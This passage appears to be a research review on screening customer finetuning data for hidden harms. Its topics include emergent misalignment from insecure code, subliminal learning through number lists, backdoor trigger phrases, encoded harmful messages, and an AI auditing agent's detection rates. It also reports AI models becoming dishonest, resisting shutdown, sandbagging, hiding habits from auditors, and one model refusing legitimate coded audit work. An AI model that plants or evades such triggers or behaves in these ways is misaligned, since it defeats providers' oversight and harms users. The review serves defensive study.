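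Betley and colleagues also finetuned models on a control file with the same insecure replies, but in which the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Only the prompts differed between the two files, so the code alone can't have caused the misbehavior. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from what a reply implies about its author. Putting a security flaw in a user's program suggests malice unless the user asked for it for a legitimate reason.

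A check that scans only the replies would treat both files alike, but one that scans each reply with its prompt could tell them apart. A competent programmer reviewing the insecure examples one by one would reject many of them. Reviewing individual examples can therefore catch this kind of dataset, provided the reviewer looks for security flaws as well as hate and violence.

The educational control file later proved less harmless than it had seemed, and a reviewer would have had good reason to flag its code, at least with GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on the file seven times. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers worded the questions like the requests in the training data. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o trained on the educational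 file reached only 0.3%. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also reports that models trained on the educational file write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original one.

Standard questions can miss the original problem too. After finetuning on a file of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompts resembled the coding examples. A provider should therefore ask its test questions both plainly and in the style of the customer's data, which is the simplest form of targeted elicitation.

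A repaired model can still give misaligned answers to prompts that resemble the examples that misaligned it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behavior. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000, and GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the prompts that resembled the coding examples, about ten times the rate for plain questions. Many providers would probably accept a rate that low, but they would need prompts resembling the training examples to measure it.

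Open-weight models vary enormously in how they respond to such data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, finetuned eight of them on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They scored each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the behavior before finetuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A model that went from 50% deceptive answers to 70% would score 0.4. The average score ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest models. This doesn't show that newer models are immune, because the training method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched.

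The eight models finetuned on the insecure code file scored an average of zero on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues introduced and most later studies reused, but the same file raised discrimination by 0.18. Across all the datasets, finetuned models with identical rates of bad answers to those questions often differed greatly in what they did wrong, so a low overall rate isn't enough to show that a model is safe.

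### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Nadaf's results favored the explanation that a model infers from its training data what sort of speaker to imitate. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after comparing models' internal representations before and after finetuning. They found several features that correspond to badly behaved characters, or personas. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could predict which models would show it. The persona explanation fits the educational control well, since a saboteur and a helpful teacher might write the same code.

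A competing explanation is that narrow training erodes the good behavior the developer added late in training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for this, partly by comparing the gradients from the insecure and educational files. But Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject explanations based on personas and argue that bad behavior spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, as anything else a model learns would. They measured the distance in the original model between each test prompt's representation and the average representation of the training prompts. The finetuned model's answers tended to be worse when this distance was smaller, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and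 badness. They averaged prompts in small groups and reported the best-performing layer of each network. These choices probably strengthened the correlation, but it was negative in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Rewriting datasets in a different format without changing the content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. When a model was simply instructed to be evil, its answers showed no relation to distance from the training data, which suggests that finetuning does something other than switch on an evil character.

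These results count against a wholesale change of persona, which should show up everywhere. They fit better with a persona that appears only in some contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues propose. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a link between the two accounts. In its experiments, researchers trained models to have a bad habit in a particular context, such as when playing a competitive character. In all nine conditions they tried, the habit spread more widely if they had first trained the model to behave in that context much as it normally does, so distance from the training data and distance between personas may be partly the same thing.

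A provider should test both for a persona that appears everywhere and for one tied to a particular context. A general list of questions would catch the first kind, but catching the second requires prompts close to the training data. Results from those prompts may also help estimate behavior elsewhere. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) used the rate of a behavior within the training subject to predict its rate outside that subject, for models that were not used to fit the relationship. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe behavior.

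### Harmless facts that add up to one person

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published experiments on what they called weird generalization. In one, they finetuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. A more worrying experiment used 90 short questions and answers about personal matters. Each answer was harmless and could have come from many people, but together they matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The rest of the file was about 3,000 ordinary examples.

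The finetuned GPT-4.1 behaved normally on most prompts but took on Hitler's identity on prompts that resembled the 90 examples. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that context, and 11% of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. None of the facts had taught the model to behave badly, but together they identified a person, and the model could fill in the rest of his character from its pre-training.

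The dataset of personal facts is the closest parallel in finetuning research to structuring, which means splitting a large deposit into smaller ones that fall just under the reporting limit. Each fact is unremarkable, and only the collection identifies the person. Insecure code is a weaker parallel because each example already contains a flaw that an expert could find.

The reviewer has to ask whether the answers could all describe one person and, if so, who. With enough answers, the evidence is overwhelming. If ten unrelated facts are each true of one person in ten, all ten are true of only about one person in ten billion.

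Finding enough of these examples is harder. The 90 examples made up 2.9% of the file, so a reviewer who read 50 examples at random would typically see one or two of them, and about 23% of the time would see none. To find ten, the reviewer would have to read about 340 examples. A provider could do better by using software to group similar examples and then asking a language model what the answers in each group have in common.

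Some files describe a single person for good reasons. A museum might want a chatbot that talks like Marie Curie, and many companies have a mascot with a life story. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested the same idea with facts in a prompt instead of in training data. It used 16 innocuous facts about each of 44 real and fictional people, 20 of whom were benign, including Curie and Nelson Mandela. A check that flagged every file whose facts converged on one person would also flag files about these benign people, so the reviewer also has to consider who the person is.

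A behavioral check could also catch the model by asking who it is, but only if the prompts resemble the relevant part of the file. Checking where the facts came from would help less, because anyone can copy true facts from an encyclopedia.

### How well people and models predict side effects

Reviewers who read a whole dataset may still not be able to tell how it will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave machine learning researchers datasets of about 150 examples that looked like ordinary training data. Each dataset was known to cause at least one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving, and the participants had to guess which. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviors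 and any of them counted as correct. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86% on the same datasets.

Both scores are inflated because two-thirds of the datasets made a model trained on them more likely to resist shutdown. Always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers' score. The researchers would have scored 21% and the model 57% if the only correct answer were the behavior each dataset was meant to cause, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The model still did clearly better than the researchers, and it is also much cheaper for a provider to use.

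Ye and colleagues had assembled datasets with surprising effects, so their test may have been harder than predicting the effects of an ordinary file. But it was easier than a provider's job in that participants knew every dataset had a side effect and had a list of eight to choose from. They never had to decide whether a file was harmful, so the study does not measure a false positive rate.

Ye and colleagues also mention a case from real development, in which a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. The effect was discovered only after deployment. Since a leading developer missed this effect in its own training data, a provider can hardly expect its customers to foresee similar effects in theirs.

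Even a reviewer who notices a pattern in the training data can look for the wrong change in the model. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) finetuned one model to favor sports teams from the American South and another to favor teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but in similar ways and without a clear lean to either side. The models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having. They also became less coherent.

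### Number sequences that pass on a preference

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described training data that can pass on a preference without any visible sign of it. They told GPT-4.1 (the "teacher") that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers, then finetuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 (the "student") on the rest. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the published version, the student named its teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite.

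Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It also worked when the teacher wrote computer code, and it could transmit misalignment as well as a love of owls. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and the student were the same underlying model.

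Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, but couldn't use GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offered them finetuning. The effect appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Google's Gemma 3 4B, but hardly at all in Mistral's Ministral 8B. In Qwen, training on 10,000 lists of numbers raised the share of answers naming Donald Trump as the favorite politician from 0.06% to about 78%. But some animals became less popular after training on numbers generated by a model that favored them, and lists of chess moves worked less well than numbers.

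Other studies found the effect to be widespread but uneven. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new kinds of task. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. A finetuning file with 200 examples is therefore unlikely to have this effect.

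Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reported that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected the filters had let some meaningful hints through. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers couldn't pick out those associated with a trait better than chance. The dependence on a shared model is also evidence against hidden hints, because a different model should have been able to learn from any readable clue about owls in the lists.

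Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists by a panda-loving teacher from lists by an ordinary one. Its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. This is useless for judging one list, but a dataset-level check could in principle average the scores of many lists. If the classifier's tiny advantage is real, the two kinds of list differ in average score by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Averaging over 10,000 independent lists would reduce the random error to a hundredth of a standard deviation, making the difference easy to detect.

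This only works for someone who already has lists from both teachers. A provider with an unknown customer's file doesn't know which trait to look for. Even if it could tell that the numbers didn't come from an ordinary teacher, the cause might be a harmless instruction to be cheerful.

### Why imitation can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the subject of the data matters so little. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and that giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ_T. The teacher's output on some list of numbers then differs from the student's by about J·Δ_T, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step of size η that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

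Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T

Multiplying the two changes together as a dot product gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η · |J · Δ_T|²

Because a square can't be negative, the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, and they move closer whenever the two models' outputs differ at all.

Suppose the trait changed two weights by (3, 1), and the output on numbers responds to those weights with strengths (1, 2). The teacher's output changes by 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. With η at 0.1, the student's weights move by (0.5, 1), and the dot product of this move with the trait's change is 2.5. The student has moved towards the owl-loving teacher although the output had nothing to do with owls. If the student had started from different weights, it would have had a different J, so the formula would no longer contain a square and the student could move in any direction.

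The proof covers only one small training step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) emphasizes, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no meaning. A student with the same starting weights learned to copy only those three outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% by chance.

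At 78% of the steps, learning to copy the outputs also pushed the student slightly towards recognizing digits. The gradients for copying and digit recognition were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the small pushes accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part of the gradient at each step, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the outputs as well as before. This would be an excellent defense, but a provider would need to know the unwanted trait in advance.

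The theorem also doesn't quite fit the owl experiment, in which the teacher had received an instruction and its weights hadn't changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap. It found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the data. Removing the vector from the teacher while it was writing eliminated nearly all the effect on the student. Instructions that didn't act like a steering vector didn't pass to the student.

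The same vector changes number lists in ways peculiar to each model, which would explain why a different model can't learn the trait from them. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether these changes have any meaning. For instance, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Random noise in the weights should weaken such learned associations, but when teacher and student shared the same noise, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. The signal seems to depend largely on accidental connections inside the network, which can't be found by reading the data, however carefully.

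### Asking where the data came from

If a provider finds nothing suspicious in a file, it can still ask where the data came from. If a model wrote the replies, the provider would want to know which model it was, whether anyone had finetuned it, and what instructions it had. Subliminal learning is unlikely if the customer wrote the file by hand or used an unrelated model, but the provider should look more closely if the replies came from a version of the model the customer wants to finetune.

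The provider can then test the teacher. Direct questions will reveal a preference for owls, and standard questions will probably reveal misalignment, even though the teacher's numbers look ordinary. The provider can run the same tests on the finetuned student, but only the teacher's instructions, not the numbers, show which traits to ask about. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead identifies the trait from the changes that finetuning made to the student's weights, without using the data.

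Honest customers could easily run into this problem. A company might instruct a model to play a blunt sales assistant, collect its best replies, and finetune the same model on them so that it no longer needs the instructions. The finetuned model could take on more of the character than the company intended. Such a customer can show the provider the instructions.

A dishonest customer can lie about where their data came from. Banks have the same problem when they ask about the source of money, but they can request a contract or a tax return, and no document proves the origin of a text file equally well. If the customer claims to have generated the data on the provider's service, the provider could check its own records, but only if it keeps them, which raises privacy concerns. Customers who downloaded a public dataset may not know which models wrote it.

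If the answers are unsatisfactory, the provider can offer a different base model, since the trait rarely transfers between models. It could also have the original model, without any special instructions, write new replies to the same prompts. Hadley and Gultepe mention that paraphrasing replies or shuffling the numbers also destroys the signal. All of these have drawbacks for customers who chose their teacher because it wrote better replies, and shuffling would ruin any list whose order matters.

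Providers may have to check the provenance of more than the text. Some finetuning uses reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own replies and a second model scores them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a scoring model's hidden trait can reach the student through the scores alone. The customer's file could then be entirely harmless, and the provider would need to check which model gave the scores.

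## An AI agent that audits finetuning jobs

Targeted elicitation requires someone to study each customer's file before testing the model. Egler and colleagues gave this work to an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools and decides what to do next after each result. Their study, published in October 2025, is probably still the most direct evidence on how well a provider could screen finetuning jobs this way.

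Earlier auditing agents played games in which they looked for a flaw that researchers had hidden in a model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* says agents suit these games because researchers can start any number of them from the same point, whereas a person who has played once knows the answer. These games always contain a flaw, but many finetuning jobs are harmless, so an agent that screens them must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong.

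### How an audit works

The agent has access to the uploaded dataset, the original model and the finetuned model. Egler and colleagues assume that the original model is harmless, so the agent only has to judge what finetuning changed. It has up to six tools:

- a viewer that shows one training example at a time
- a summary of the whole dataset, which smaller models write after reading it in chunks of 100 examples and copying out any suspicious ones
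- a way to send the same prompt to both models and compare the replies
- a standard benchmark, the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues wrote to measure refusals
- a tailored benchmark, in which the agent changes those requests to resemble the training data
- a Python interpreter for running short programs

The agent's instructions don't mention any particular kind of harmful job, because Egler and colleagues wanted it to handle new ones. The agent usually reads some examples, forms a suspicion and then tests it on the models. For example, when it audited a model trained on Kashmiri text, it found nothing wrong with the data, which covered subjects such as geography and culture. The agent then sent the model harmful requests in several languages. The model refused in English, German and French, but seemed to attempt an answer in Kashmiri. Most of what it wrote was gibberish, so the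 agent concluded that the risk was limited.

The clue from the data can greatly change the test results. One of the harmful test files had a few bad examples hidden among many ordinary ones. The model trained on it gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the requests in the standard benchmark, which looks safe. When the agent adapted the benchmark to resemble the suspicious examples, the rate rose to 51%. The original model's rate on the adapted benchmark was 5.3%, so the changed requests alone can't explain the increase.

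At the end the agent writes a report and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 2 mean minimal risk, 5 and 6 mean moderate risk, and 9 and 10 mean severe and systematic failures.

An audit with only the viewer and the model queries took about 24 steps and several minutes, and cost about $1. The finetuning jobs cost $120 on average, so the audit added less than 1% to the cost. The benchmarks and the summary cost extra.

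### The thirteen test jobs

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones. They had run all thirteen on OpenAI's finetuning service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and every finetuned model had passed the company's checks.

Two of the harmful jobs taught a model to drop its refusals when it received a particular instruction, and two taught it to exchange encoded harmful messages. A fifth made it misbehave after a trigger phrase. In the sixth, only 1% of the examples were harmful. The seventh used insecure code to cause emergent misalignment, and the eighth used number lists from a misaligned teacher model to cause misalignment through subliminal learning.

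OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of these files. Two of the files included text from HelpSteer, a popular set of conversations with helpful answers, and the tool flags almost 11% of HelpSteer's examples. In the file with 1% harmful examples, the tool flagged only harmless ones, so a provider relying on it would have kept all the harmful examples.

HelpSteer was also one of the five harmless jobs. The others were the everyday instructions in Alpaca, the Kashmiri text, a file that matched protein sequences with diseases, and the educational version of the insecure code. These are sensible choices because three of the five look strange or alarming, so they test whether the agent overreacts.

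Some of the harmful jobs contain examples that don't look innocuous. A programmer who read the insecure code would reject much of it, and one file repeats the same odd instruction in all 1,000 examples. The number lists are the clearest case of data that would pass any reviewer. The overall detection rate therefore partly measures how well the agent detects files that an attentive person could also have caught.

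### Results by tool set

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The stronger Claude Opus 4 was available, but its safeguards made it refuse to deal with coded text and some dangerous subjects. A provider that wants to use its best model as an auditor would need to exempt it from such safeguards.

Egler and colleagues ran 20 separate audits of every model with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

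| Tools | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Model queries only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Dataset viewer only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Viewer and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Viewer, queries, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Viewer, queries, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
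| Viewer, queries, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Viewer, queries, tailored benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An agent that could only talk to the models did little better than guessing because it had nothing to guide its questions. Reading the data was the most useful single ability. An agent with the full set of tools achieved the best result at a 1% false positive rate, detecting 56.2% of the harmful jobs it audited.

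With no false positives allowed, the agent's detection rate was 45.3% with the tailored benchmark and 1.9% with the standard one. This is the study's best evidence for targeted elicitation, because both sets of tools let the agent read the data and question the models, and both used the same list of requests.

The summary also raised the detection rate by 36 points at zero false positives. Without it, the agent reads only some of the examples and can easily miss harmful ones that make up 1% of a large file. Egler and colleagues found that the agent needed the summary to detect one such job. But that job is one of eight, so it accounts for at most 12.5 of the 36 points. The summary must have helped with other jobs too, or made harmless ones look safer. In its reports on several harmless files, the agent mentions that the summary showed no suspicious pattern, which may have kept those files'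 scores down.

With all the tools, the agent caught each of the eight jobs at least once in 20 tries. The subliminal learning job was the hardest to catch. When the agent did flag that model, it was often because it suspected the prompts were worded to get around refusals. In one audit it gave the model a 6 even though the finetuned model gave slightly fewer harmful answers on the benchmark than the original (4.3% against 5.3%). The verdict was reasonable, but the evidence for it was weak. None of the five harmless jobs contained number lists, so the test can't show whether the agent would have been just as suspicious of lists from an ordinary teacher.

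The agent did better than expected on the coded jobs. It learned both codes from the training examples and used them to question the model, although it had more trouble with the more elaborate one. It gave some of its highest scores to the model with the trigger phrase. Egler and colleagues suspect that this is because Sonnet 4's own training data described such models. If so, the agent may do worse on a kind of harm that nobody has written about yet.

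Other auditors did worse than Sonnet 4. With the viewer and model queries, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, compared with Sonnet 4's 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gave harmless jobs suitably low scores but couldn't get the harmful models to misbehave.

Egler and colleagues expect opponents who know about the agent to try data that it can't understand or that distracts it. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a sophisticated opponent might succeed.

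### Why more tools did not always help

Giving the agent the summary as well as the tailored benchmark cut detection at a 1% false positive rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding Python raised it to 56.2%. That 52-point gain overstates how much Python helps, because the two largest sets of tools have identical AUCs and nearly equal detection rates at a 5% false positive rate.

The scores are whole numbers, so only a few thresholds are possible. With the full set of tools, a threshold of 9 flagged 90 of the 160 audits of harmful jobs and one of the 100 audits of harmless jobs. Avoiding that false positive would require a threshold of 10, which only ten audits of harmful jobs reached. The detection rate therefore falls from 56.2% to 6.2% because of a single audit of a harmless job. Without Python, at least one audit of a harmless job scored as high as any audit of a harmful one, so every threshold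 that caught harmful jobs also produced a false positive. The 4.2% isn't a whole number of audits out of 160, so it must be an interpolation between two thresholds.

A finer scale might solve part of this problem. The provider could ask for a score out of 100, or use the benchmark results to break ties.

Another reason is that more tools let the agent find more faults, including real ones in harmless models, so scores rose for both harmful and harmless jobs. A sufficiently capable auditor can get almost any model to say something harmful if it tries hard enough. Comparing the finetuned model with the original should limit this problem, but only if the agent tests the original just as hard.

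Tools can distract an agent as well. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden bad habits, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to them. They then gave an agent various tools, but no training data, and measured how often it identified the habit. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, but only 30.9% when it could also read another auditing program's conversations with the model. Agents that read summaries of these conversations asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of them pursued ideas from the other program, such as self-preservation, that agents without that tool almost never raised.

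Agents also left good tools unused. One tool lets the agent give a model raw text to continue outside the usual chat format, which can reveal things that the model hides in conversation. The agent never used this tool in two-thirds of the audits where it was available, and its success rate stayed at about 35%. When software automatically produced a varied set of texts and collected the results for the agent, the rate rose to 58%. A finetuning provider could similarly always run the summary and a few tailored benchmarks before the agent starts, instead of relying on the agent to run them.

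Agents may give the wrong answer even when they have good evidence. In one case, the summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agents mistook this for flattery.

### Combining ten audits

Scores for the same model varied from one audit to the next, partly because an agent can focus too heavily on a few examples. Egler and colleagues therefore tried a second design, in which ten agents audit the job separately and another agent reads their reports, investigates further and gives the final score.

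They tested this with only the viewer and model queries. The detection rate rose from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false positives, and from 40.4% to 55.8% at a 5% false positive rate. The first gain is much larger because one audit with a stray high score can ruin the result when no false positives are allowed, and the final agent can correct such a score after seeing nine others.

Suppose a provider audits each job ten times and flags it if at least three audits give it a high score. If each audit gives a high score to a harmless job 5% of the time and to a harmful job 50% of the time, and the audits are independent, the provider will flag about 1% of harmless jobs and 95% of harmful ones.

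The real detection rate was far below 95%, probably because the audits weren't independent in this sense. If a job is so well disguised that each agent has only a 5% chance of noticing, a majority vote of ten agents will nearly always miss it. The detection rate would be close to half if the combined audit reliably recognized about four of the eight jobs and missed the rest. Similarly, all ten agents could wrongly flag a harmless job that has one very alarming feature.

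At $1 per audit, ten audits and a final one would cost at least $11, or about 9% of the price of an average job in the study. A provider could save money by running one audit on every job and nine more only when the first score is high or doubtful. Nobody seems to have tested the combined design with the full set of tools.

### What a 1% false positive rate means here

The main result depends on one false positive in 100 audits. If those audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate would be 0.03% to 5.4%. At the upper end, the agent would flag more than one in 20 harmless jobs.

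The true uncertainty is greater, because the 100 audits covered only five models. Asking 20 doctors to examine each of five healthy people tells us a lot about how much doctors disagree, but little about how often they would misdiagnose the rest of the population. Audits of one model share its data and its quirks, so their scores tend to be similar. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size,

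n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where n is the total number of audits, m is the number per model, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two audits of the same model. With n = 100, m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the result is about 15. If ρ were 1, so that all audits of a model agreed, there would be just five independent observations. Five harmless jobs without a single false alarm would be compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 52%.

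Egler and colleagues don't report ρ, but it is unlikely to be zero. The protein job, for example, received high scores on average, so a provider with many customers in biology could see far more false alarms than one whose customers mostly build shopping assistants. The five jobs also weren't a random sample of customer uploads. They included unusually difficult cases, so the agent may perform better in ordinary use than it did here.

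The 56.2% detection rate is also less certain than 160 audits would suggest, since it comes from only eight jobs. Another eight could easily have given 30% or 80%. The rate is probably a little optimistic too, because the best of nine sets of tools, and the threshold that suited it, were chosen after seeing the results.

A provider would need to audit about 300 independent harmless jobs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%. Creating those jobs would cost about $36,000 at the average price in the study. A provider with thousands of past jobs could instead audit a random sample of them for a few hundred dollars and have people check each one the agent flags. That would be a much better use of money than auditing the same five models another hundred times.

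### Harmless jobs with real faults

Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were partly justified. The model trained on protein data gave very confident answers that particular sequences caused particular diseases, even for sequences it had not been trained on, where the original model's answers had expressed doubt. It also answered some questions about biological weapons that the original had refused, as long as they resembled its training data. The agent rated it 6. The agent's developers counted it as harmless because the data was legitimate, but a provider would surely want to know about these changes before releasing the model.

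The educational code file also received a 6 in one audit. The model trained on it still refused harmful requests, but when asked for ordinary programming help, it often wrote code with security flaws without warning the user.

Alpaca is a milder case. After GPT-4.1 was finetuned on 1,000 Alpaca examples, 7.3% of its answers to the standard benchmark were harmful, compared with 5.3% for the original model. The difference could be chance, and it is far smaller than the damage Alpaca did to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. But in one audit, the agent disguised a harmful request, and the finetuned model answered it while the original recognized it and refused. In another audit, the agent tried many requests, found no serious weakness and gave the model a score of 2.

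If a job counts as harmful whenever its model is harmful, then the protein and code jobs should arguably be labeled harmful. Relabeling them would lower the false positive rate at any given threshold, but it could also lower the detection rate, because a threshold of 9 would miss a model that scored 6. Egler and colleagues reasonably chose labels that separate deliberate misuse from ordinary finetuning, but the agent's instructions cover only how dangerous the model is, not what the customer intended. A provider would do better to have the agent judge both how dangerous the model is and whether the data looks designed to make it so. The protein company could then get help repairing its model without being accused of an attack.

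### Related methods from 2026

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a finetuned model to describe what it has learned, rather than questioning it from outside. They make hundreds of finetuned copies of one base model, each with a known habit, and train one small set of added weights that makes all the copies report their habits. When they attach these weights to a new finetuned copy, it often reports its habit too. A provider would need to train the weights only once for each base model, and wouldn't need the customer's data.

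They tested this on nine models from the same coded family as two of Egler and colleagues' jobs. Software summarized each model's answers as five guesses about its behavior, and on average one of the five was right 57.8% of the time. Seven of the nine models revealed their behavior in at least one of five attempts. The models' answers disclosed that they would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the code.

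That 57.8% is hard to compare with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because Shenoy and colleagues counted a success if any of five guesses was right and didn't measure how often a harmless model would falsely report bad behavior. False reports are a real risk with this method. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), models that sandbagged reported it in 33.0% of their answers, but other misbehaving models that didn't sandbag still reported it in 15.8%. On the AuditBench models, an agent equipped with the added weights succeeded 59% of the time, about the same as the 58% that Sheshadri and colleagues got with their best tool. AuditBench also has no harmless models, so neither figure shows how many innocent customers a provider would wrongly flag.

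Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, try to predict the harm before the model is finetuned. An agent searches a file of 1,000 examples, typically reads 100 to 200 of them, and writes a report on any pattern that could corrupt a model. Another step scores how strongly the data pushes towards a particular fault, such as deception or flattery, and how broadly it pushes towards bad behavior. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how common the fault is after finetuning and how prone the original model was to it. Chen and colleagues tested the forecasts on five models and a number of datasets that they had kept out of the fitting, and got an AUC of 0.80.

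Current language models did much worse when they simply read 100 examples and made a forecast, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. This is compatible with the better result that Ye and colleagues got with GPT-5.6, because they only asked which side effect a dataset had. Chen and colleagues asked whether a particular fault would appear at all, which is closer to what a provider needs to know.

The forecasts' AUC is a little lower than the 0.85 that Egler and colleagues' agent achieved by reading the data alone, but forecasting was harder in some ways because the forecasting agent had to predict each fault in each model separately. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the forecasts were right 69.7% of the time. Their detection rate was therefore 39 percentage points higher than their false positive rate, so a detection rate of 70%, for example, would come with a false positive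 rate of 31%. That is too inaccurate for any provider to block jobs on, but the forecasts might still be useful for deciding which jobs to give a combined audit, especially since they don't require a finetuned model.

They can also identify the examples responsible. Chen and colleagues used them to clean 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that OpenAI's finetuning filter accepts. Models trained on the remaining examples usually gave fewer bad answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was too small to be sure of.

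Providers sometimes can't look at the training data, for example because a customer's contract forbids it. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit for such cases that compares the original and finetuned models' next-word probabilities across a fixed list of tasks. The audit tries to find the task in which somebody has planted biased content, so it works only if the list includes that task. An agent that can read the training file doesn't have this limitation, because it can choose what to test based on what the file contains.

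None of these studies repeats Egler and colleagues' experiment with a newer auditor, and outsiders will soon be unable to repeat it exactly because OpenAI is closing its self-serve finetuning. Researchers could use open-weight models instead. They would not have OpenAI's own checks as a first filter, but they could include hundreds of harmless jobs.

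## Checks that read a model's internal activations

An auditor who chats with a finetuned model sees only its output. The provider also has the weights, so it can record the model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. These may reveal a change that didn't show up in the model's answers to the auditor.

### Traits as directions

He and colleagues ranked training examples by comparing activations, which are lists of numbers. Each layer of a language model produces one list for every token and passes it to the next layer. One can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the step from one point to another as a direction.

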